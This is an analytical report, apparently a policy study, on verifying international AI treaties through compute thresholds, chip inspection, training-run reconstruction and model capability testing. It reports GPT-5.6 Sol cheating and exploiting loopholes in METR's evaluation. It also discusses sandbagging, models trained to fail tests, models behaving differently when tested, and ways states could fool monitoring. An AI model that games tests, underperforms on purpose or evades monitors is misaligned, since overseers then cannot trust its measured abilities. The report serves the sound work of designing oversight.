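Electricity records, like satellite images, may not distinguish a data centre from other facilities. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, which is unusual for an office but normal for a cold store or a smelter. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile state can refuse. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 MW but would struggle to visit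 every site above 0.1 MW, and the smallest data centres fit inside a 12-metre container.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that if a state actively conceals a facility, inspectors cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of this range would be difficult to hide, because it would involve many builders, suppliers and staff, any of whom might talk. A site a hundredth of that size employs far fewer people, so there would be fewer potential informants, and satellite images are also least useful for sites that small.

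A limit measured in megawatts also allows more computing power each year, because chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. That would raise computing power per megawatt from about 840 to 2,290 H100-equivalents. If satellites could still detect only sites above 10 MW, they could miss a site with up to about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the earlier efficiency and 22,900 at the later one.

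### What a lower threshold does to the search

At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. In the same time, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the parties lower a threshold by a factor of ten, the smallest cluster that could exceed it within a month also shrinks by a factor of ten.

| Training compute | H100s needed for a 29-day run | H100s needed for a one-year run |
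|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 7,900 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 790 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 79 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 8 |

Proposed caps on training compute range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Violating a 10²⁵ cap over a month requires a site about large enough for satellites to usually detect. At 10²⁴, the site could look like a supermarket from above. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 0.07% of the world's stock, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put at more than 15 million in January 2026.

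The last column shows that a project willing to train for a year could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with about 790 chips, so satellites can't be relied on to detect training runs even at that threshold. Training this slowly gives someone more time to reveal the project, and a rival who starts six months later with better methods may finish first. These drawbacks matter less if the treaty has stopped everyone else's large projects.

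Lowering the threshold still catches more dangerous projects, but the gain is limited because smaller projects are harder to find. In the earlier worked example, suppose algorithmic progress has left a compute rule covering only 40 of 100 dangerous projects, and inspectors catch 90% of those, or 36. If the parties lower the threshold to cover 30 smaller dangerous projects, and inspectors catch only 20% of them, the total rises to 42. It would rise to 63 if small projects were as easy to find as large ones. The parties must also inspect many more harmless sites to catch those six additional projects.

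Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into keeping new chips inside the monitored system, preventing misuse of the chips already inside it, and finding those outside. They judge that the search for hidden chips would fail first as thresholds fall. Inspectors check declared chips one by one, so covering smaller projects requires more checks but does not in itself make each check less reliable. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

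*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends concentrating on chips for similar reasons. A complete chip registry shows that 1,000 chips are missing, wherever they are hidden. Searching for buildings cannot replace a registry, so it is best used as a check on one.

### Reconstructing a training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips have been doing. Shavit's scheme combines records on the chips with records that the developer keeps:

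1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory. It then calculates a hash, a short code that would change if any number in the copy changed, and saves the code for inspectors.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors select chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the saved codes.
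4. For every code, the developer must supply a transcript of the training that produced it. The transcript goes onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
5. The trusted cluster repeats a few short stretches of training, each from one intermediate version to the next, and compares the results with the transcript. Small differences are normal because the hardware introduces noise.
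6. If the transcript passes, the cluster checks it against the treaty's rules, such as a limit on total FLOP, and tells the inspectors only the outcome.

The saved copy can identify the training run that produced it, because it contains millions or billions of numbers that a different training history is extremely unlikely to reproduce. Inspectors need to repeat only part of the run, whereas a full repeat would cost as much as the original.

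They also need to visit only some of the chips. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of a forbidden run is roughly:

q = (k/C) × (1 − e^(−ft))

k is the number of chips in the run, C is the number the state owns, f is how many copies a chip saves per day and t is the number of days between inspections. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors must examine about ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q) chips while it lasts. Suppose a state with 100,000 H100s uses 314 of them at full speed for a year, enough for 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With f = 0.1 and t = 30, q is about 0.3%, so a 90% chance of detection takes 771 inspections a year.

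| Training compute of the forbidden run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

A lower threshold therefore also increases the number of inspectors needed to monitor declared chips. In 2023, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. His estimate assumed that there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. With today's 20.2 million chips and the other assumptions unchanged, the treaty would need about 470 inspectors. To catch runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need about 4,700.

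The 90% figure applies only to runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. A copy saved before the run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation, since the developer could have stopped there, and a run that barely exceeds the limit leaves few copies from after that point. The parties can compensate by having inspectors look for runs half the size of the ones they want to stop, but this requires twice as many inspections.

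A more serious problem is that nobody has shown how to detect every false transcript. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the repetition test, and a state could spend more on a forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, so a developer must commit to a transcript without knowing how they will examine it. The scheme also requires chips with suitable security features, which many older ones lack. Because the same chips run climate models and other scientific work, Shavit would exempt some of them until inspectors can reliably recognise AI training.

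Baker and colleagues would use such checks for compute accounting, in which a state shows that permitted work used all of its chips' capacity. The usefulness of this method depends on its margin of error. If inspectors can account for 95% of the capacity of a 100,000-chip data centre, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days. That margin would be harmless under a treaty threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it would make a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP almost unenforceable at that site.

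### Telling training from other work

A less intrusive approach is workload classification, which infers what chips are doing from outward signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processors are. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the operators in these tests were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises training as another workload, and accuracy falls when a developer divides a run among several cloud companies.

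Even with honest operators, 95% accuracy would leave a lot of follow-up work. Suppose a state promises to use certain data centres only for running models, and 10 of the 1,000 jobs there are secretly training. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of each kind of job would flag 9 or 10 of the training jobs and about 50 of the permitted ones. That would help inspectors decide where to look, but they would have to examine some 60 jobs by other means, and about five in six of those would be permitted.

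Ansari expects that building a version that can withstand deception will take engineering effort but no fundamental research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more doubtful where the operator is a state, though it suggests that temporary access to the code would help by showing inspectors what permitted work looks like. Until someone runs the adversarial test, the more doubtful view seems better supported.

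Inspectors could also make training physically difficult by limiting the connections between groups of chips. During pre-training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a full set of updates takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while an answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. If groups of 128 chips had fast connections within the group but very slow ones to the outside, they could still run a model that answers users but would be inefficient for large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anyone's code.

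Reinforcement learning weakens both methods because much of it is inference. The model generates many answers, another program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The adjustments can take a tiny share of the compute, as they did with AlphaGo Zero. Chips generating practice answers look much like chips serving customers to an outside observer, and both send out text. Power readings do not show whether the answers are later used to adjust the weights.

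Online reinforcement learning also creates a problem for Shavit's scheme, which makes forgery harder partly by having developers record a hash of their training data before they begin. The model produces its own data as it trains, so developers have no data to hash in advance. Shavit left this problem unsolved in 2023, before reasoning training became a major source of new capabilities.

A treaty could permit only chips that cannot train models, but most chips that run models today can also train them. MIRI notes that even the specialised inference chips now on sale might be of some use to a determined state for training, so manufacturers would have to design new inference-only chips.

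### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some have more than one rating because a simple version is available but a secure one is not.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections |
| Near term | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, built-in off-switches |
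| Speculative | Training that starts only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are among the least developed. Ansari rates physical inspection as the only verification method usable now. The other available tools mainly help a government monitor or restrict companies under its authority. These ratings come from one researcher's reading of the literature, not from experiments, but Ansari chose the more cautious source where sources disagreed.

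Counting operations on the chip illustrates the gap. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software may be able to interfere with them. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to one estimate, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. The whole process would therefore take at least five and a half years. The compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 400-fold in that time, even at the slowest rate in the earlier table, which is threefold a year.

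Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a small second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processors in a cluster could jointly certify that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or the model. Opening the case would erase the keys used to sign these certifications. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, without waiting for a new generation.

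Perfect security may be unnecessary. Ansari notes that a well-equipped state could probably alter a single chip in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for traces. A hidden weakness built into every chip during design or manufacture is the greater danger, because it would leave no signs of tampering and every inspection would appear to go well. Each side would therefore want to examine how the chips it relied on for proof were designed and made.

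Until better hardware exists, inspectors can compensate with greater access to facilities and staff. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, although how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. As a last resort, a state could switch its chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that the data centre has no power, which is far easier than checking that it isn't training a model. Here too, the easiest rule to verify is the least selective, since Barnett points out that a shutdown would also end the benefits of running existing models.

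### Training across scattered sites

Developers have learned to train a model at several sites with much less communication between the sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest projects. If they can, slow connections between groups of chips would no longer be much of an obstacle.

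If a developer spreads 10,000 H100s over ten sites and loses a fifth of their output to poor coordination, the training run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 36 days instead of 29. Each site contributes only 10²⁴ FLOP and uses about 1 MW, so a rule that applied to each site separately would miss the project. The treaty therefore has to count the total compute used for each model, wherever the work takes place. Shavit makes a similar point about several companies that each contribute a few chips, and suggests that international inspectors treat the world's chips as a single pool when choosing which to examine.

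Dividing a project also gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the ten small sites, they would find at least one about 65% of the time. That may still be lower than their chance of finding one large site. The chances also may not be independent, because a state that hides one site well will probably hide the others well too. MIRI warns that monitoring only large data centres gives cheats a reason to use small ones.

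Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of clusters that escape monitoring, or lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins. Both would bring more ordinary users under inspection. A chip registry works better than satellites against scattered training, because the number of missing chips is the same however their owner distributes them.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips

All the methods described so far are meant to detect training. According to Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Producing a million tokens with it, enough for several books, takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is a little over eight minutes of computing for one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, though chips are often less efficient when they run models. Memory is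 the main constraint on running the model. Its weights take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so three chips could be enough.

No satellite could detect three chips, and no practical registry would show that they were missing. Running a model at scale still takes many chips, which limits plans that depend on millions of copies, but this does little to stop someone who needs a single good answer about a pathogen.

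The timing of detection is therefore as important as its probability. In Shavit's main example, inspectors find a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, so the developer may have had the finished model for up to a month. Shavit notes that inspectors could instead look for runs that have used only a fraction of the limit and catch them in progress, but this requires more inspections because the chips have left less evidence by then. In Gan's terms, the time left to respond may run out when training ends, even if the rival is still years from using the model widely.

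Destroying the model afterwards would not restore confidence. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive, and Barnett doubts that a state wanting to return to compliance could ever prove it had deleted every copy, even if it had. Its rivals would have to monitor every cluster capable of running the model, including many too small for any of the methods above.

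## Testing models: can dangerous capabilities be verified between states?

Inspectors are unlikely to find the few chips that run a finished model, so a treaty concerned with what the model can do needs a way to test it. The testers have to measure the model's abilities, estimate how much harm those abilities could cause, and confirm that the model they tested is the one the state uses. They have to do this without learning secrets that the state has good reason to keep.

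### Measuring a capability

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol often broke the rules or exploited loopholes, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

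R&D World reports how much the result depended on the treatment of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Since the longest tasks take people about a day, 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

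If a treaty had banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, the same set of attempts would have put Sol at less than half the limit or more than 11 times the limit, depending on the scoring rule. The parties could agree on a rule in advance, but the right choice isn't obvious. METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do. The parties to a treaty would be more concerned with danger, and a model that finds a way around the rules of a test has also shown an ability.

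The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from September 2026 for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The two runs used different harnesses, the programs that pass the model each task and keep track of earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost $19,000 to obtain, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

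According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off, 34 points above its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI had already noticed the harness's effect on scores with Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

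Testing every model with the same harness is a good way to compare them, but verifying a treaty would require measuring the most each model can do. If the treaty limit were 80%, a state could present Astra with the Standard harness and pass without falsifying anything. The developer usually knows which settings work best, but a foreign tester may not.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

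A model that succeeds in a simulated attack on a computer network evidently has that capability, unless someone gave it the answers beforehand. A failure is much harder to interpret. The testers may have used a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped the attempt too early, or the developer may have trained the model to fail. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

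Chance makes it even harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute has run successive models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6 did not complete it in any of ten attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists its success rate as below 5%, but ten failures can't establish that. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 attempts without a success. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for an attacker, who would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

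These figures also apply only to the amount of computing the testers allowed. In the network attack, performance improved by up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A state could get better performance from the same model by using more computing than the inspectors did.

Testers can narrow the gap if they are allowed to fine-tune the model or examine its inner workings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a treaty would need proof of sufficient elicitation, but warns that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

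A treaty would therefore be safer if a capability test could bring a model under the treaty's limits but never exempt one from them. In the earlier worked example, adding a test to a compute rule stopped fewer dangerous projects than the compute rule alone if passing the test earned an exemption, but more if either rule was enough to stop a project. But the developer of a harmless model above the compute limit could not get an exemption.

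### From a test score to harm

Even an accurate score would not measure how much a model helps someone cause harm. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions written by experts, the best models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. These scores do not establish whether a novice with such a model would do much better in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.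 Neither group received protocols or advice about which materials to use.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

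After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. For the three main tasks together, the interval was 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, that range means between 46 and 155 would succeed with AI.

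The interval is wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take about 630 participants, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

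The trial is good evidence that a model with high test scores doesn't automatically make novices competent in a laboratory, but weak evidence that AI gives little help. Hong and colleagues say their result should not be used as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors and novices' skill in using AI will probably change. The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have, since they had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The trial also did not study trained biologists, whom a state weapons programme would employ.

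Such trials are also slow compared with AI development. Two of the companies released new models before the trial ended, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. If a treaty based its limits on such trials, they would always reflect models that the leading developers had already replaced.

### Can one threshold fit every developer?

Anterola and colleagues try to turn statements about capability into thresholds that would apply equally to every company. For misuse, they compare the expected yearly harm with and without AI. For each type of attack, the additional harm is:

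ΔH = N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it.

The method works best for cyberattacks, because past incidents provide some data. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that open access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the additional harm below $1 billion, a developer's safeguards would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the unrestricted level.

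These figures are illustrative, because Anterola and colleagues chose the values for how AI changes each kind of attack and how well safeguards work. They also assume no benefit from AI in defence. Nearly three-quarters of the additional harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders can use AI too. Even if better defence cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion that open access would add more than $1 billion in harm is therefore fairly robust to this assumption, but the exact reduction in access that a developer needs is sensitive to it.

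Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that a model would cross by completing the 32-step network attack, using a harness fixed in advance and 100 million tokens per attempt. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Both models came out in April 2026, and none of the earlier models in the comparison had completed it. To stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success is enough to meet this requirement.

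A simple rule of this kind has advantages for a treaty, because inspectors with access to the model could repeat the test and a success would be hard to dispute. The estimate of harm is less useful between states, because it mostly concerns criminals who gain access to a company's model. Screening customers or reducing public access would not reduce the danger from a government that builds a model for its own cyberattacks.

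Anterola and colleagues could not produce a usable threshold for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Current models help most with planning, while the main obstacles are physical or depend on practical skill. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at the planning stage from 50% to 100%, and the chance of completing all the other stages is 0.1%. The overall chance would rise from 0.05% to 0.1%. That is still small, but expected deaths would double, which matters a great deal if an attack could kill millions.

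An attacker can also get through some stages in more than one way. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27%, so a calculation that considers only one route would understate the danger.

The larger problem is that nobody can check the calculation against experience, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there are no useful figures for how often people attempt them or how often they succeed. Under a future threshold described by Anterola and colleagues, experts would estimate how much AI helps at the stages with physical and practical obstacles, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model might cross the threshold if it doubled the chance of a successful attack in the simulation's more pessimistic results. Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates.

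For AI that speeds up AI research, they don't try to estimate harm. Their threshold is progress at least five times faster than the past trend, sustained for at least three months. They measure progress with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and apply the rule to Mythos Preview using Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times faster, well below the threshold.

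This threshold is easy to calculate, but a company would probably cross it late. It would have to gain about 20 points in three months, more than Anthropic gained in the entire baseline year. The score also measures progress made before the newest model could contribute to research, so the acceleration may already be greater by the time anyone detects it. A treaty would face the added problem that a state can keep its best model secret or delay its release. Even a real acceleration might come from more computing power or staff instead of automated research, though Anterola and colleagues reasonably argue that it would be a concern whatever the cause.

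### Which model did the inspectors test?

A state could pass a test by presenting a weaker model than the one it uses. A cryptographic commitment could guard against this without requiring inspectors to see the model's weights. When the inspectors test the model, its developer calculates a hash of the weights, the same kind of short code that Shavit's scheme uses for training records, and the inspectors keep it. Later, they ask for a hash of the model running in a data centre and check that the two match.

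An operator could report the old hash while running a different model. To prevent this, the model can run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and signs its results with a secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as largely solved in principle but estimates that a usable version will take one to four years. When the study appeared in November 2024, Nvidia's version worked on only one H100 at a time, too few for a leading model. The study also says existing chips are probably not secure enough to rely on against a well-resourced state.

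A secure commitment would prove to a rival that the same weights and code were present during the test and at a later inspection, but it would not show what the model can do. A hash of the weights alone would not reveal a change of harness like the one that raised Astra's score. The commitment could also cover the harness, but the state could still combine the same weights with better software on chips that nobody monitors.

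Requiring the released model to match the tested one exactly may also be too strict, because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. A secure record of every change could show that the released model is only a slightly altered version of the tested one. The parties would then have to decide how much alteration to allow, and even cheap retraining can give a published model new abilities.

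A commitment also cannot show that the state has no better model elsewhere. Inspectors could come closer to showing this by linking the test to the training records. They would repeat parts of a declared training run and check that the hash of its final weights matches that of the model they tested. If they could also account for all of the state's chips, they would know that they had tested the model from every large training run. This would be the most valuable kind of proof, but it would be only as accurate as the chip count.

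Intelligence services could add some evidence by looking for signs that a state uses much more capable AI than it has declared, such as unusual economic or military gains. They would be least likely to notice AI used for AI research or cyber operations, two of the most worrying uses.

### Testing without taking secrets

Inspectors also need access to the model, which creates a conflict between transparency and security, as in arms control. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips that relies on trusted execution environments, could reduce this conflict. In the method the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, both sides first examine and approve the testing program. The developer then supplies the model, and the inspectors supply the questions. Both sides learn the result, but neither sees what the other supplied. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for the developer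 to train a model specifically for them.

The inspectors would learn how a particular model scored on their test, but not whether a different prompt or harness would have produced a higher score. The developer also has to accept questions it cannot read, so it will want to limit how much information leaves the chip. A single verdict of "above" or "below" the limit reveals very little, while thousands of full answers could reveal a good deal about the model. The UN board thinks confidential computing already allows some forms of verification but is unlikely to be secure against everything a state could do.

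A thorough search for hidden abilities needs more freedom than a fixed list of questions allows. Testers may want to try new prompts, add tools, fine-tune the model or look at its internal workings. They could do this in a neutral data centre that the two states build and guard together. If the security held, a rival could be much more confident that the testers had tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that it may still be difficult to know whether the state being tested has brought the right model, so the parties would also need a commitment. That state would also have to bring some of its most valuable secrets into a building it does not fully control.

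The same study also suggests using an AI tester that both states trust. It could try many approaches, as a human expert would, and report only the final result. But each state would first have to verify that the tester was competent, that the other state had not biased it, and that the model being tested could not manipulate it.

Researchers disagree about how soon states could rely on such methods. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but could become so after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would require new verification hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run private computations. In the UN board's brief, experts disagree more widely about verification hardware that would work between states. The optimists expect production at scale to take two years and tens of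 millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it impossible.

Even if the optimists are right, the hardware would mainly show which program ran on which model. It would not reveal sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

People with enough access could learn things that current hardware cannot prove. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, along with a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and answered questions from a risk questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post, because it drew on sensitive information. This arrangement may work between a company and an outside tester, but a state would have little reason to trust a report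 that its rival had to approve.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving evaluators much closer access. According to an interview in The Indian Express with Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with the same access as an employee and could follow training as it happened. Agreed checkpoints would apply once a model showed specified dangerous abilities.

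This could solve several problems. An evaluator who sees the developer's own experiments would know which harness and settings give the best results, and would be more likely to notice if staff trained a model to fail tests. An evaluator who follows a model from training to release can be more confident that the tested model is the one in use. Because testing would start before training ended, a government might learn of a dangerous ability in time to stop the run.

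An evaluation's value to a rival state would depend on who the evaluator was. An American evaluator at Anthropic might reassure the US government, but China would have little more reason to believe that person than the company. A Chinese or international evaluator would be more convincing to China, but would also see the training methods that American companies most want to protect. States might reduce the risk of leaks by having inspectors live on site with limited contact with their home country, so that they could pass on only the facts the treaty required. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises this option for reviews of computer code.

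Amodei's proposal was not meant to build trust with China in this way. The same essay called for blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights, to preserve the American lead. When a reporter asked about the calls to slow development and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, China's Foreign Ministry replied that threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a response to the framing, not a position on any particular mechanism. He expects Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits of such proposals and their effect on competition.

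Chinese practice would have to change as well. Regulators there can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public, but the rules don't give an outside evaluator a continuing role during development. A Chinese standards committee names models deceiving their evaluators as a risk and asks developers to check safety during training, but its guidance is not legally binding.

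The two governments agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI. Zhao thinks the most practical topics to start with are incident reporting, uncontrollable AI agents, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. None of these would require either country to let the other test its best models.

Embedded evaluators would also see only the laboratories that admitted them. A government could put evaluators in all its leading companies and still train a model at a military site, which even accurate reports from those companies would not cover.

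## Rules in force: how measurable thresholds have worked so far

No rival states have verified an AI treaty with each other. The closest evidence comes from rules that one side sets alone, such as American export controls on chips, the EU's threshold for training compute, and the limits that AI companies set for their own models. These rules show how people respond to a threshold when money is at stake. They are weaker evidence about verification, because China never agreed to the export controls and companies do most of their own measuring.

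### Chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to DIGITIMES, an electronics trade publication, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and transmission bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both, so the company built versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. These were legal, like the cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons that navies built in the 1920s. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the 2022 limits hindered large clusters but never restricted the performance of the processors themselves.

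The bandwidth limit made some sense because chips that train a large model constantly exchange updates, but bandwidth turned out to be a weak proxy for a chip's usefulness in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips below the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The 2023 rule dropped the bandwidth limit. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia had designed its chips for the Chinese market around that limit.

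The US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its earlier threshold with two measures. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 at 8-bit precision, this is roughly 1,980 × 8, or 15,800. Performance density, as Rhodium Group's *All In* explains, is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls cover data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more.

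The density measure stops buyers from getting round the limit by using more, smaller chips. Suppose a manufacturer halved a chip that scored 5,000 and measured 800 square millimetres. Each half would score only 2,500, but its density would still be 6.25, so the strictest controls would still apply. They would not apply to quarters, because each would score 1,250 and the density test begins at a score of 1,600. But the buyer would need four times as many chips and far more connections between them.

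BIS also created a lower tier for less powerful chips, which sellers could export to China after giving notice. For a chip of moderate density, this tier began at 2,400. Nvidia's next model for the Chinese market, the H20, scored about 2,370. The rule did not limit fast memory, which is valuable for running a trained model, and the H20 had plenty of it.

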